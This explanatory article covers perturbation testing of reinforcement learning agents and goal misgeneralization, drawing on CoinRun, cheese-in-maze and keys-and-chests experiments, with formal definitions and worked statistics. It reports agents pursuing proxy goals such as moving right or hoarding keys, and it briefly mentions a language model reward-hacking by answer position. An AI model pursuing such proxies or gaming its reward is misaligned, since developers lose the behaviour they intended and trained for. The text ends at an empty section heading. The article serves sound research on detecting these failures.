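# Perturbation testing of reinforcement learning agents: finding out which features of the environment they follow

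## What is a proxy goal, and why does good training performance not rule one out?

Perturbation testing is a way to find out what a trained reinforcement learning agent pursues. A tester takes an agent that performs well, changes something in its environment, such as the position or colour of the object it should reach, and watches which feature the agent's behaviour follows. Testers do this because a high score in training does not show what the agent pursues.

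In reinforcement learning, a branch of machine learning, a system called the *agent* learns by trial and error. At each step it observes its environment, takes an action and receives a number called the *reward*. Its *policy* is the rule it uses to choose actions from what it observes. The aim is to find a policy that maximizes the expected sum of rewards (Murphy, 2024, *Reinforcement Learning*). The sum an agent collects in one attempt is its *return*. Most set-ups also discount rewards, multiplying each one by a factor γ, slightly below 1, for every step that passes before it arrives, so an agent earns more by reaching the same object sooner.

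Environments usually come in many versions. A *level* is one configuration, such as a maze with its walls and objects in place, and the *level space* is the set of all levels that the tester or trainer can construct. Building levels by hand is slow, so researchers use *procedural generation*, in which a program builds them from random numbers. *Leveraging Procedural Generation to Benchmark Reinforcement Learning* (Cobbe, Hesse and colleagues, 2019) introduced Procgen, a set of 16 small video games in which the generator determines the layout, the artwork, and where and when things appear. Such a program defines a probability distribution over levels. An agent learns on levels from the *training distribution*, and an evaluator tests it on levels from a *test distribution*, which may or may not be the same. *A Survey of Zero-shot Generalisation in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021) treats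 the gap between training and test performance as a measure of how well an agent generalizes.

A *factor* is any property of levels that can vary, such as an object's position, its colour or the number of doors. In *domain randomization* the trainer draws the factors at random from a fixed distribution. Randomizing a factor makes it useless as a cue. Tobin, Fong and colleagues (2017), in *Domain Randomization for Transferring Deep Neural Networks*, used the method to train an object detector (not a reinforcement learning agent) on crude simulated pictures with random textures, lighting, clutter and camera positions. The detector then located real objects to within about 1.5 centimetres. Because each object's texture changed at random from picture to picture, the detector could not use colour to tell which object to find and had to rely on size and shape.

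### A maze with the cheese in the corner

In one example, a mouse starts in the centre of a five-by-five maze, and a piece of cheese lies in the top right corner, six steps away by the shortest route. The mouse gets a reward of 1 the first time it reaches the cheese and nothing for anything else, and the discount factor is 0.9. The *intended goal*, meaning what the reward should make the agent pursue, is "go to the cheese". A mouse that takes the shortest route gets its reward on the sixth step, after five discounts, for a return of 0.9⁵, or about 0.59.

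An agent that had learned "go to the corner" and ignored the cheese would walk the same six steps and also get 0.59. Whatever the wall layout or the mouse's starting position, the two rules lead to the same steps and the same rewards at the same times, as long as the cheese is in the top right corner. "Go to the corner" is a *proxy goal*, a goal that differs from the intended one but leads to nearly the same behaviour in training, though not elsewhere. Training adjusts the agent according to the rewards it collects, which are identical here under either goal.

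### Goal misgeneralization and what it requires

If someone moves the cheese after training, an agent that pursues the corner will still go there as skilfully as before and ignore the cheese. *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Langosco, Koch and colleagues, 2022) formally defines this kind of failure. *Goal misgeneralization* occurs when an agent in an environment unlike its training still acts capably but earns little reward because it appears to optimize something other than the training reward. In the paper's best-known example, an agent trained on a platform game with a coin always at the far end ran past the coin after it was moved. An agent that acts incompetently in the altered level shows a *capability failure* instead.

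The reward function in these cases is correct, which distinguishes goal misgeneralization from misspecification, where the designers give the system a faulty goal. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) lists the two as different routes to an AI system with goals its developers did not intend. In *Goal Misgeneralization*, Shah, Varma and colleagues (2022) extend the definition to learning systems of any kind and require that the system still be able to achieve the intended goal in the new situation. On their account, pursuing a goal only means behaving in a way that fits it, so nobody has to find a desire or a stored description of the goal inside the network. *A Definition of Catastrophic Performance* (2026) notes that Langosco and colleagues do not formally define what counts as low reward, which leaves part of the definition imprecise.

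Langosco and colleagues name two necessary conditions for goal misgeneralization. Training must be diverse enough to give the agent robust skills, and some proxy must correlate with the intended goal during training but diverge from it later.

Diverse training is the usual cure for poor generalization, but it also gives an agent the skill to pursue a wrong goal well. The Procgen experiments show what happens without it. Cobbe and colleagues trained agents on sets of 100 to 100,000 levels and tested them on new ones. Agents trained on small sets strongly overfitted in almost every game, and closing the gap between training and test performance took as many as 10,000 levels. When agents instead played one fixed sequence of levels repeatedly, they became competent at the opening levels, but a test on a random sequence showed that they had learned almost nothing about the game in general. An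 agent that has only memorized moves gets stuck when a wall shifts, so it cannot competently pursue the corner or any other goal.

This failure requires a proxy because the agent earned high reward in training, so whatever it pursues must have gone along with reward there. Langosco and colleagues regard the two conditions for the failure, diverse training and an available proxy, as easy to meet, since almost every real problem calls for diverse training and complex environments contain many proxies. Meeting both conditions does not guarantee the failure. They argue that the outcome depends mostly on inductive bias, the tendency of a network and its training algorithm to favor some solutions over others. They expect the agent to learn a proxy instead of the intended goal when the proxy relies on simpler features or lets the agent succeed more often along the way.

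### Distinguishing levels

Moving the cheese does not always distinguish the two goals. The table gives the returns in three versions of the invented maze, all with the same walls and starting square.

| Where the cheese lies | Agent goes to the cheese | Agent goes to the corner and stays |
|---|---|---|
| In the top right corner, 6 steps away | 0.59 | 0.59 |
| On the only shortest route to the corner, 3 steps away | 0.81 | 0.81 |
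| In a dead end on the other side, 4 steps away | 0.73 | 0 |

When the cheese is halfway along the route, the agent heading for the corner picks it up on the way, as early as any agent could. Only the dead-end level distinguishes this agent from one that seeks the cheese. An agent's *regret* in a level is the return of the best possible policy there minus the agent's own return. The corner-seeker's regret is 0.73 in the dead-end level and zero in the other two.

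In *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret*, Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2025) call a level *non-distinguishing* if every policy that is best for the proxy goal is also best for the intended goal. They call a level *distinguishing* if some policy that is best for the proxy goal does badly on the intended goal.

In symbols, let θ be a level, π a policy, *R* the reward function for the intended goal and *R̃* the one for the proxy. The expected return of π in θ is

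$$V^R(\pi;\theta)=\mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_{t=0}^{\infty}\gamma^t R(s_t,a_t,s_{t+1})\Big],$$

where $s_t$ is the state of the environment at step *t* and $a_t$ the action the agent takes. The level is non-distinguishing if

$$\arg\max_{\pi} V^{\tilde R}(\pi;\theta)\subseteq \arg\max_{\pi} V^{R}(\pi;\theta).$$

To say what "badly" means, the definition uses a constant *C* ≥ 0 and the set of policies whose return comes within *C* of the best:

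$$\arg\text{-}C\text{-}\max_{\pi} V^R(\pi;\theta)=\{\pi : V^R(\pi;\theta)\ge \max_{\pi'}V^R(\pi';\theta)-C\}.$$

The level is *C*-distinguishing if

$$\arg\max_{\pi} V^{\tilde R}(\pi;\theta)\not\subseteq \arg\text{-}C\text{-}\max_{\pi} V^{R}(\pi;\theta).$$

The dead-end maze is *C*-distinguishing for any *C* below 0.73. At *C* = 0, every level falls into one class or the other. At higher values, some levels belong to neither, because pursuing the proxy there lowers the return, but never by more than *C*. *C* also lets the tester specify how low a return must be to count as failure, though only relative to the best return possible on that level.

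The word "some" in the definition matters because a particular agent with the wrong goal may still do tolerably well on a level that meets the definition. Suppose the proxy gives a reward of 1 for the first arrival in the corner. An agent in the dead-end maze could go to the corner, turn round and fetch the cheese on its sixteenth step, for a return of 0.21. Another could stay in the corner and get a return of 0. Both are optimal under the proxy, but with *C* set at 0.6, only the agent that fetches the cheese is good enough. Abdel Sadek and colleagues therefore give such levels the full name "possibly proxy distinguishing".

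### Why more levels of the same kind do not help

An agent's expected return over a whole training distribution Λ is the average of its returns in the individual levels:

$$V^R(\pi;\Lambda)=\mathbb{E}_{\theta\sim\Lambda}\big[V^R(\pi;\theta)\big].$$

Suppose every level in Λ is non-distinguishing. A policy that is best for the proxy in each level is then also best for the intended goal, so it already earns the highest possible average reward. Training for longer or on more such levels doesn't change this, so the reward never penalizes the proxy. More levels can still close the gap in the agent's ability to get around unfamiliar walls, as Cobbe and colleagues did with 10,000 levels. Langosco and colleagues took their games from Procgen, a suite built to force agents to generalize, but the agents still learned proxies. Correcting the goal required varying the position of the coin.

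Friedl, Ward and colleagues (2026) give a more general form of the argument in *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge*. They call a training environment ambiguous between two goals if both goals have the same set of optimal policies under every distribution that the developers train on. They prove that if a training method could output any agent that is fully capable on those distributions, and the two goals diverge substantially elsewhere, the method may output an agent that pursues the wrong goal. The proof does not establish how often this happens. It would not apply to a method with a built-in bias towards the intended goal, but the training score could not show whether a given method has that bias. Shah and colleagues similarly point out that two settings of a network's weights can fit the training data equally well but differ on the test data. Inductive bias and chance determine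 which one training produces. Part of that chance comes from the *seed*, the random number that fixes a run's initial weights and the order of its levels.

Testing behaviour that the reward leaves open is useful only if that behaviour is consistent rather than erratic. Brown and Young (2026), in *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, tested 108 agents that had learned to reach objects of a particular colour and shape in mazes with one object each. They put each agent in mazes with two objects, a choice it had not faced in training. From part of the results they computed a score for each object, and the scores correctly predicted which of two objects an agent would reach more often in about 90% of the remaining pairs. These agents had fairly consistent preferences that their training reward did not require.

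### From the 2019 proposals to a cycle of testing

The idea of looking for such preferences by experiment developed in 2019, in online discussion of "inner alignment", the problem of getting a trained system to pursue the objective that its developers trained it on. *Concrete experiments in inner alignment* (Hubinger, 2019) listed experiments that seemed feasible at the time. One was to train an agent where several simple objectives would explain the reward equally well, then test it where those objectives call for different behavior. On 23 September 2019, Hubinger published a fuller plan that used a maze. A green arrow marks the exit in training, but at test time the arrow is somewhere else. The position is the intended goal and the object is the proxy, the reverse of the cheese maze. Which one is the proxy depends on what the designer wanted and can't be determined from the training levels.

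Matthew Barnett answered within days with a maze of keys and chests, which Langosco and colleagues credit as the source of their own version. The agent earns reward only by opening chests, and each chest uses up a key. In training, chests are plentiful and keys scarce, so an agent that focuses on gathering keys will do well. In the test, keys are plentiful and chests scarce. Barnett also suggested writing two programs, one that collects keys as well as possible and one that opens chests as well as possible, and seeing which the trained agent resembles.

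Both proposals are *perturbation tests*, in which the tester runs a trained agent in deliberately altered levels to see which factor its behaviour follows. They were meant to show that the failure happens at all, but the same procedure can also be one step in repairing it. For example, the tester might train the mouse with the cheese in the corner, then test it with the cheese elsewhere. If the mouse heads for the corner, the tester can randomize the cheese's position in the next round of training, as Tobin and colleagues randomized texture, so that going to the corner no longer reliably earns reward. The new agent needs testing too, because it may have learned another coincidence, such as the cheese always being the only yellow thing in the maze. A *cue conflict*, a level in which two features that always went together in training belong to different objects, would expose this. The tester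 could offer white cheese and a yellow key, and if the mouse goes for the key, randomize colour next.

A person can run this cycle by hand, one suspicion at a time. *Unsupervised environment design* instead uses an adversary, a program that selects or builds levels throughout training, usually ones where the agent's regret is high. Either way, the repair depends on two assumptions that Abdel Sadek and colleagues make explicit: the trainer can train the agent in the distinguishing levels once they are found, and the reward is still correct in those levels. Both are easy to meet in the maze, because the cheese can be placed anywhere and the agent is rewarded for reaching it wherever it is.

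## How is a perturbation test designed and scored?

Most of the work in a perturbation test comes before the agent runs. A tester who moves the cheese and watches the mouse can't easily interpret the result without knowing what else changed along with the cheese and how often the mouse would step on it by luck.

### Choosing factors and building levels

The tester starts by listing the features that the agent might follow. For the mouse, these could be the position, colour and shape of the cheese, its distance from the start, and the walls around it. The tester then counts how often each pair of features points to the same object across a large sample of training levels. The test needs to separate the pairs that always agree. If a program generates the levels, the tester can also find such pairs by reading its code.

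The list of features is the test's weak point, because a tester can only separate features that somebody has thought of. Scimeca, Oh and colleagues (2021) encountered this problem with image classifiers in *Which Shortcut Cues Will DNNs Choose?*. They trained networks on pictures of faces in which age, gender and ethnicity each predicted the correct label perfectly, then measured how much each cue accounted for the networks' answers on faces that mixed the cues. None of the three was enough to explain the networks' perfect accuracy on faces where the cues agreed, which suggested that the networks also used a cue nobody had labelled.

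Next, the tester builds levels that separate the tied features and tries to keep everything else the same, which is difficult. Atrey, Clary and Jensen (2019), in *Exploratory Not Explanatory*, call an intervention "fat-hand" if it unintentionally alters something else that matters. Moving the cheese usually changes its distance from the mouse, and changing an object's colour or shape can affect whether the agent sees it. Langosco and colleagues trained a maze agent to reach a yellow line, then gave it a choice between a yellow gem and a red line. Ramanauskas and Şimşek (2023), in *Colour versus Shape Goal Misgeneralization in Reinforcement Learning*, found that shrinking the picture to the agent's 64-by-64-pixel view erased the line in about half of the levels and the gem in about a fifth. In those levels, the agent could not see both objects, so it wasn't choosing between them. For their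 own tests, Ramanauskas and Şimşek redrew the objects in pure colours, used only small mazes, and removed dead ends so that neither object could block the way to the other. Training one agent then took 40 minutes of graphics-processor time instead of 40 hours, so they could train over 1,000.

An agent may also score lower on an altered level because the level is harder. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents are not even close to Human Intelligence*, Blüml, Tatai and colleagues (2025) therefore recommend changes that make a task easier, or at least no harder, for people. They had more than 100 people play 15 Atari games and one variation of each. People scored higher on 13 of the 15 variations, so added difficulty probably doesn't explain the agents' lower scores on those 13.

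Before the test, the tester writes down what each hypothesis predicts. Atrey and colleagues suggest a fixed form for this, in which a claim about what the agent has learned must end with a predicted behaviour that an experiment could fail to find. The tester should also fix the levels in advance. *Beyond Single-Axis Testing* (2026), a study of robot policies, generated all starting states and disturbances before the evaluation and used the same set for every model. This prevented anyone from picking convenient levels afterwards and ensured that no model did better because it was given easier ones.

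In their basic experiment, Ramanauskas and Şimşek trained 100 agents that differed only in their seed and tested each on the same 1,000 levels, which they had held out of training. They scored preference as the share of levels in which the agent reached one object before the other. They scored capability as the average number of steps the agent took, which was about 4 for a trained agent and 96 for one moving at random. The tester needs both scores because a capable agent with no preference and an agent moving at random would both reach each object first about half the time.

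### One change, a conflict, or a full grid

The simplest design changes one factor and leaves the rest alone. For example, the tester might turn the cheese white but keep its shape and position. If the mouse stops going to it, colour mattered. If the mouse keeps going to it, colour may still matter, because the mouse may follow either colour or shape, whichever is available. Changing either factor alone would then make that factor look irrelevant. A mouse that goes only to things that are both yellow and wedge-shaped will stop after either change, so each feature can be mistaken for a goal in its own right.

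Combined effects of this sort occur in tests of robots run by vision-language-action models, networks that turn camera images and written instructions into movements. *LIBERO-Plus* (2025) found significant interactions between pairs of disturbances. *VLA-GAUGE* (2026) uses single-factor tests to find local sensitivities and choose how strong a disturbance should be, but adds combined tests because isolated ones often miss limits that combinations expose. Both papers measure capability, by checking whether the robot still completes its task, but single-factor tests of goals have the same weakness.

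A cue-conflict level makes the agent choose between two features. A few such levels can show clearly which feature the agent follows when the two disagree, but not how much its ordinary behaviour depends on each. *Revisiting Shape and Texture Reliance with Category-Separability-Calibrated Suppression* (2026) draws this distinction. It has mattered in image recognition, where networks shown the shape of one thing with the texture of another tended to name the texture. Burgert, Stoll and colleagues (2025), in *ImageNet-trained CNNs are not biased towards texture*, instead suppressed one feature at a time. A standard network kept 80% of its accuracy when they smoothed the texture away but only 28% when they shuffled small pieces of the picture, which destroys local shape. They argue that a network can follow one feature in a conflict because it is more conspicuous, even if the network depends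 more on another, and that a test with two cues overlooks any third.

When a test puts two features in conflict, the ratio of choices between them can be misleading. Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *On the Reliability of Cue Conflict and Beyond*, point out that a network that recognizes the shape in 8% of pictures and the texture in 2% gets the same ratio as one with 80% and 20%. They also object to counting only the answers the tester had in mind, since the network's real answer may be something else. In a maze, the equivalent precautions are to report the levels in which the agent reached neither object and to include an object that no hypothesis predicts the agent will choose. Lampinen, Roy and colleagues (2021) included such an object in *Tell me why! Explanations support learning relational and causal structure*. They trained reinforcement learning agents to pick an object that was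 unique in colour, shape and texture. In the test, one object was unique in colour, another in shape, a third in texture, and the fourth in none of these.

The most thorough design lays out every combination of features as a grid. Scimeca and colleagues train on the diagonal, where the first colour always comes with the first shape, the second with the second, and so on, and then test on all the cells. Suppose there are *K* features with *L* values each. Let $X_{i_1,\ldots,i_K}$ be a picture whose features take the values $i_1$ to $i_K$, and let *f* be the network, which answers with one of the numbers from 1 to *L*. Its score for feature *k* is

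$$\mathrm{acc}_k(f)=\frac{1}{L^K}\sum_{i_1,\ldots,i_K}\Pr\big[f(X_{i_1,\ldots,i_K})=i_k\big].$$

A network that follows only feature *k* scores 1 on *k* and 1/*L* on every other feature, because each of the others agrees with *k* by chance in one cell out of *L*. No network can score 1 on two features at once.

Training can cover more than the diagonal and still leave cells for the test. *DiagViB-6* (2021), a set of image tests, shows five of the nine combinations of three shapes and three hues in training and holds back the other four. *Distinguishing rule- and exemplar-based generalization in learning systems* (2021) explains how the extra cells change what the test can reveal. Suppose colour determines the correct label, and training shows three of the four combinations of two colours and two shapes. A learner that has learned the rule will label the fourth by its colour, but one that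 compares new things with remembered examples has no basis for choosing, because the fourth combination shares its colour with one example and its shape with another. If training had shown only the two diagonal cells, colour and shape would have predicted the label equally well.

An agent may also fail on a withheld combination only because the combination is new. *Imitating Interactive Intelligence* (2020) controlled for this by comparing agents trained without orange ducks with agents trained for the same number of episodes without any restriction. The restricted agents still met ducks in other colours and other orange things during training. They did only slightly worse on tasks involving orange ducks, so novelty alone did little harm there.

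A full grid grows quickly as features are added. Six features with three values each make 729 combinations, so a tester with many candidate features can usually test every combination of only a few of them.

### Touching an object by accident

In the platform game CoinRun, an agent that has only learned to go right will still pick up many coins in its path, so a raw count of coins overstates how much it pursues them.

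Langosco and colleagues corrected for this by working out how often an agent would collect an invisible coin, which gives the rate for an agent that ignores the coin completely. Agents trained with the coin always at the far end missed the moved coin less often than this baseline predicts. The coin therefore seems to have had some influence on them, although they usually ran past it.

Armstrong, Maranhão and colleagues (2023), in *CoinRun*, used a different baseline, a simple program that cycles between moving right, jumping right and moving right and down. It got the coin in 55.50% of levels, while their trained agent got it in 59.13% of 50,000 levels. The margin of error on the agent's rate is about 0.4 percentage points, so the gap of 3.63 points is unlikely to be due to chance. It still isn't good evidence that the agent was pursuing the coin. The trained agent can dodge monsters and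 lava, which the program can't, so it survives to pass more coins. Armstrong and colleagues think this may explain the whole difference, and they saw the agent jumping against the right-hand wall with the coin in plain view behind it. An invisible coin is a better control because the tester can use it with the same trained agent, which keeps skill constant. The different baselines also make the two papers' scores hard to compare, as Armstrong and colleagues acknowledge.

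When there are two objects, accidental contact limits how strong a preference can look. Ramanauskas and Şimşek put an agent in mazes with a yellow line, which it had learned to reach, and an invisible object. It stepped on the invisible object first about 20% of the time. They therefore treat 80% as a full preference. If accidents are equally common in both directions, a tester can correct for them. Let *b* be the accident rate, *p* the share of levels in which the agent reaches object A first, and *q* the share in which it was heading for A. Then

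$$p=q(1-b)+(1-q)b,\qquad\text{so}\qquad q=\frac{p-b}{1-2b}.$$

If *b* is 0.2, an observed 80% means that the agent was heading for A every time, and 65% means that it was heading for A three times in four. A tester can also discard the levels where an accident was unavoidable. In their test with the gem and the line, Langosco and colleagues left out cases where the agent had to pass through the line to get to the gem.

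### A worked example

Suppose the mouse's mazes contain objects in three colours and three shapes. Every training maze has a yellow wedge, which earns the reward, and one other object, which earns nothing and is neither yellow nor a wedge. The mouse therefore meets five of the nine combinations of colour and shape in training.

| | Wedge | Key | Ring |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Yellow** | rewarded | withheld | withheld |
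| **White** | withheld | unrewarded | unrewarded |
| **Red** | withheld | unrewarded | unrewarded |

The mouse might have learned to go to anything yellow, or it might have learned to go to any wedge. It might go only to objects with both features, or to any object with at least one. Or each feature might add equally to the mouse's preference for an object, so that it prefers a yellow wedge to a yellow key, and a yellow key to a red ring.

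The tester places two objects at random in each test maze and records which one the mouse reaches first. In trials with an invisible object, the mouse reached that object first by accident 10% of the time, so a full preference shows up as 90% and indifference as 50%. The table gives the predicted percentage of mazes in which the mouse reaches the first object of each pair before the second.

| Pair of objects | Yellow | Wedge | Both required | Either is enough | Each adds appeal |
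|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yellow key, white wedge | 90 | 10 | 50 | 50 | 50 |
| Yellow key, red ring | 90 | 50 | 50 | 90 | 90 |
| White wedge, red key | 50 | 90 | 50 | 90 | 90 |
| Yellow wedge, yellow key | 50 | 90 | 90 | 50 | 90 |

The pair with the yellow key and the white wedge is the cue conflict. This pair alone identifies a mouse that follows a single feature, but a result of 50% would fit all three of the goals that involve two features, as well as a mouse that wanders. The other pairs distinguish these four cases. A mouse that requires both features has no target in the first three pairs and may run out of time. This looks like incompetence, but in the last pair the same mouse heads straight for the yellow wedge.

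Say the tester runs 400 mazes with the conflicting pair, and the mouse reaches the yellow key first in 352 of them, or 88%. The usual approximate 95% confidence interval for a share *p* of *n* trials is

$$p\pm1.96\sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}}=0.88\pm0.032,$$

or roughly 85% to 91%. That range includes the 90% predicted for a mouse that follows yellow and excludes both 50% and 10%. Forty mazes would have given a margin of about 10 points, still enough to rule out indifference, though not to measure a weaker preference with any precision.

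This interval describes one trained mouse. Suppose the tester trains ten with different seeds, and eight of them choose the yellow key 88% of the time while the other two choose it 50% of the time. Pooling all 4,000 mazes gives 80.4%, with a margin of just over one point, but none of the ten mice chooses the yellow key at close to that rate. To estimate what the training procedure tends to produce, the tester should count each mouse as one observation, which widens the interval to about 69% to 92%. Plotting every agent separately, as Ramanauskas and Şimşek do, also helps, because an average would hide the two mice that behave differently.

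### Why attention maps do not replace the test

A quicker alternative to a perturbation test is to look at a *saliency map*, also called an attention or importance map. This is a heat map laid over the agent's view that marks the parts of the picture with the most influence on the network's output. One way to make it is to blur one small region at a time and measure how much the output changes. Atrey and colleagues surveyed how researchers had used such maps on reinforcement learning agents and found 46 claims in 11 papers. Only three of the claims came with any further experimental evidence.

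Atrey and colleagues then tested some claims of this type. In the game Breakout, where a player bounces a ball to knock out bricks, a map highlighted the area around a gap in the wall of bricks, and a popular explanation was that agents learn to aim for such gaps. When they shifted the bricks sideways, the highlighted area did not follow the gap, as it should have if the explanation were right. In Amidar, a maze game, the map highlighted the displayed score as strongly as the player's figure. They altered the score in four ways, which hurt the agent's play to differing degrees, but the maps hardly changed, so a tester looking only at the maps could not have told which alterations mattered.

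An importance map can also highlight all the right objects and still mislead. Blüml and colleagues describe agents trained on Pong, a simple form of video tennis, that had learned to judge the ball's height from the opponent's paddle, which follows the ball up and down. Their maps highlighted the ball and both paddles, which looks like sensible play. The agents played worse when researchers hid the opponent or changed how it moved. *HackAtari* (2024), which introduced a set of altered Atari games, likewise concludes that importance maps are not enough to detect such agents and that testers have to vary the environment.

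In CoinRun, Langosco and colleagues made maps for the part of the network that estimates future reward, and these highlighted the wall at the end of the level at least as much as the coin. From the maps alone, they could not rule out that the coin mattered too, or tell whether the agent was heading for the wall or just going right. To answer the second question, they built levels with an end wall that the agent could walk through. The agent carried on through the wall all 114 times it got there.

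Saliency maps can be useful before a perturbation test. In *Attention Trajectories as a Diagnostic Axis for Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Beylier, Selder and colleagues (2025) summed saliency for each object and tracked the totals throughout training. In Breakout, agents trained with two of the four algorithms ended up with about 60% of their attention on the bricks, compared with about 20% for the other two. When the colour of the bricks was changed, the first group lost almost all of their reward at some points in training, while the second group was almost unaffected. Altering a similar number of pixels in the score display and the wall above it had no measurable effect on any of the agents. Beylier and colleagues say that attention profiles alone cannot establish whether a policy uses a feature, so they rely on behavioural tests for that.

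## What do agents pursue when objects are moved or their numbers change?

Koch, Langosco and colleagues (2021), in *Objective Robustness in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, gave the first explicit demonstrations that trained agents can competently pursue the wrong goal. They moved objects in some Procgen games and changed the number of objects in another. A later version of the paper, by Langosco and colleagues (2022), adopted the term "goal misgeneralization" and added tests of the agent trained to collect a coin. The evidence is strongest for that agent. For the games with cheese and with keys, the researchers describe what the agents did but not how often they did it.

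### A coin in an unexpected place

*Quantifying Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (2018) introduced the game CoinRun to measure how well agents cope with unfamiliar levels. A character starts at the far left of a level and must get past obstacles, some of them moving, to reach a single coin at the far right. Hitting an obstacle kills the character. The only reward is a fixed one for taking the coin. The level ends when the character takes the coin, dies or uses up its 1,000 time steps. The layouts vary widely to make levels unfamiliar, but the coin is always at the end.

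Koch and colleagues trained an agent on 100,000 of these levels for 200 million steps, then put the coin at random places it could reach. The agent still avoided obstacles and enemies, but it often ran past the coin to the end of the level. It did touch some coins, but it would have touched some even if it had ignored them completely.

Koch and colleagues suggest that the agent learned to follow a direction because doing so is simple. It can keep pressing right without recognizing anything. The coin is a plain yellow object that should have been easy to pick out, so making a goal easy to see does not guarantee that an agent will learn to pursue it.

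Shah and colleagues repeated the experiment with a different learning algorithm and a network that has a memory. They trained with ten seeds, kept the best-scoring version from each run and tested it on 1,000 episodes. These agents also typically ignored the coin when it was in the middle of the level. Making the coin invisible barely changed their rewards, so they seem to have collected coins by chance. Langosco and colleagues did find that the coin had a small effect on their own agents. The two results are compatible because Shah and colleagues measured average reward while Langosco and colleagues counted missed coins, and a weak attraction might show up in only one of these measures. Averaging over the ten seeds could also hide an individual agent that did pursue the coin. Still, the failure is not limited to one algorithm or one training run.

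Both groups found that varying the coin's position in training reduces the failure. Language models can learn a similar shortcut. In *Measuring Reward Hacking and Reasoning-Answer Decoupling Under Position-Confounded Optimization* (2026), a model learned to choose answers by position because option A was always correct in training.

### Going right, or going to the wall?

In 2021, Koch and colleagues described the agent's goal as reaching "the far right end of the level", which fits what the agent did in the test. Every level ends at a wall, so an agent that kept moving right would finish in the same place as one heading for the wall. Moving the coin could not distinguish between these two goals.

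| Possible goal | Coin at the end | Coin moved | End wall that the agent can pass through |
|---|---|---|---|
| Go to the coin | Runs to the end | Goes to the coin | Goes to the coin |
| Go to the wall | Runs to the end | Runs to the end | Stops at the wall, or comes back to it |
| Keep moving right | Runs to the end | Runs to the end | Passes through and carries on |

This is why the permeable wall was necessary. Langosco and colleagues reasoned that an agent heading for the wall would stay there, or return after overshooting. Their agent did neither in any of its 114 passes. If an agent stopped at the wall 3% of the time, it would have only about a 3% chance of passing through 114 times in a row, so stopping must be rare for this agent, if it happens at all.

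The difference between heading for the wall and moving right matters when someone tries to repair the agent. A trainer who believed that the agent was heading for the wall might vary the wall's position but leave the coin beside it. Moving right would still earn the full reward in every new level, so the agent could keep moving right after retraining.

A goal that explains one failure may not be the goal the agent learned. In CoinRun, a second perturbation was needed to rule out "go to the wall". "Keep moving right" may not be the learned goal either. The character always starts at the far left, so the agent could instead have learned to move away from its starting point. To separate those two goals, a tester could start the character at the right-hand end and see whether it stays there.

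### Two proxies in one agent

The CoinRun agent has two parts, as is common in reinforcement learning. The *actor* chooses the agent's actions. The *critic* estimates how much reward the agent will get from its current situation, and the training algorithm uses these estimates to determine whether the actor's choices turned out better or worse than expected. Both parts use the output of a shared network that processes the picture.

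To find out what the critic had learned, Langosco and colleagues gave it 950 images from different stages of CoinRun levels, with and without a coin in view. This is a small version of the grid design, with position and the coin as the two factors. The critic's value estimates were much higher at the end of the level than elsewhere, and the coin made no discernible difference at any stage.

The critic had therefore also learned a proxy, but a different one from the actor's. In a typical episode with the permeable wall, its estimate was highest when the agent was just to the left of the wall, where the coin usually lies in training. The actor carried on through the wall, away from the position with the highest estimate. Langosco and colleagues call the actor's goal a "non-robust proxy of a non-robust proxy", because the actor followed a direction as a proxy for the wall, which the critic followed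 as a proxy for the coin.

They conclude that the actor and the critic have different inductive biases. Their different jobs may also help explain the split. The critic has to estimate how near and how likely the reward is, so a landmark is useful to it. The actor only has to choose the next move, and moving right was usually a good choice in training.

A tester can't infer an agent's goal from its critic. Langosco and colleagues point out that goal misgeneralization could occur even if the critic had learned the correct values. In an actor-critic agent, the critic shapes the actor during training but does not choose actions afterwards, so the actor could run past a coin that the critic values highly.

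### The cheese in the corner

Koch and colleagues ran a real version of the mouse example used so far. They modified Procgen's maze game so that the cheese was always in the upper right corner during training, then tested the agent with the cheese in random places. The agent ignored the cheese and went to the corner.

Koch and colleagues group this result with CoinRun, as another case where an agent followed position rather than a visible object. Reaching the corner of a maze takes more skill than running right, because an agent that only pressed up and right would soon hit a dead end. This agent must still have been finding its way around the walls, so it had kept its ability to solve mazes but was using it to reach the wrong place.

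*Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network* (2023) examined a network that Langosco and colleagues had trained in mazes with the cheese placed anywhere in the five-by-five region at the top right. When the cheese was elsewhere, the agent went to the top-right corner in some mazes and to the cheese in others. During training, heading for the corner brought the agent close to the cheese, but it still had to find the cheese within the region, which may explain why it learned to follow both. A tester who tried only a few mazes could easily have reported one goal and missed the other.

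Brown and Young found that mixed preferences can also come from training in stages. They trained agents to reach one object, then a different one. The agents still valued features of the first object afterwards, even those the second object lacked. Retraining an agent on a better set of levels may therefore leave some of its old proxy in place.

### More keys than chests

In CoinRun and the maze, the proxy worked because the reward always happened to be in the same place. Koch and colleagues built Keys and Chests from Barnett's proposal by adapting the Procgen game Heist. In this game, the proxy is a step towards the reward because the agent needs a key to open each chest.

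With *K* keys and *C* chests in a level, the agent can open at most

$$\min(K,C)$$

chests. The training levels had twice as many chests as keys, so the agent could turn every key into a reward. The test levels had twice as many keys as chests, which made half of the keys useless. For example, a level with four keys and eight chests offers four rewards, and so does a level with eight keys and four chests. In the first level the agent needs all the keys, while in the second it needs only four of them.

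In the test, the agent took a detour to collect all the keys before it opened the last chest. The detour earned no reward and lowered the agent's discounted return. Koch and colleagues describe the learned goal as collecting as many keys as possible while sometimes visiting chests. Langosco and colleagues suggest the agent may have learned this because keys offer more frequent signs of progress than chests do. The number of keys also limited the reward in training, so every extra key was useful.

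Another explanation is that the agent had learned a routine, "first the keys, then the chests", without treating keys as a goal in themselves. Both explanations predict that it will gather useless keys. But once no keys are left in the maze, an agent following the routine should go straight to the remaining chests. Koch and colleagues found that the agent occasionally spent the rest of an episode trying to collect the pictures of keys in the top right corner of the screen, which show the keys it is carrying, while chests were still unopened. This is evidence against the routine, at least some of the time.

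The pictures also show how hard it is to change only one thing. When keys outnumber chests, unused keys pile up in the display, so the test changes what the agent sees as well as what the keys are worth. Some of the odd behaviour may come from the unfamiliar display.

The agent's reward was much lower in the test than in training. That drop is hard to interpret on its own, because levels with different numbers of keys and chests may not offer the same total reward. Comparing the agent with the two hand-written programs that Barnett suggested would be a better measure, since they could all play the same levels.

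### When the agent changes the numbers itself

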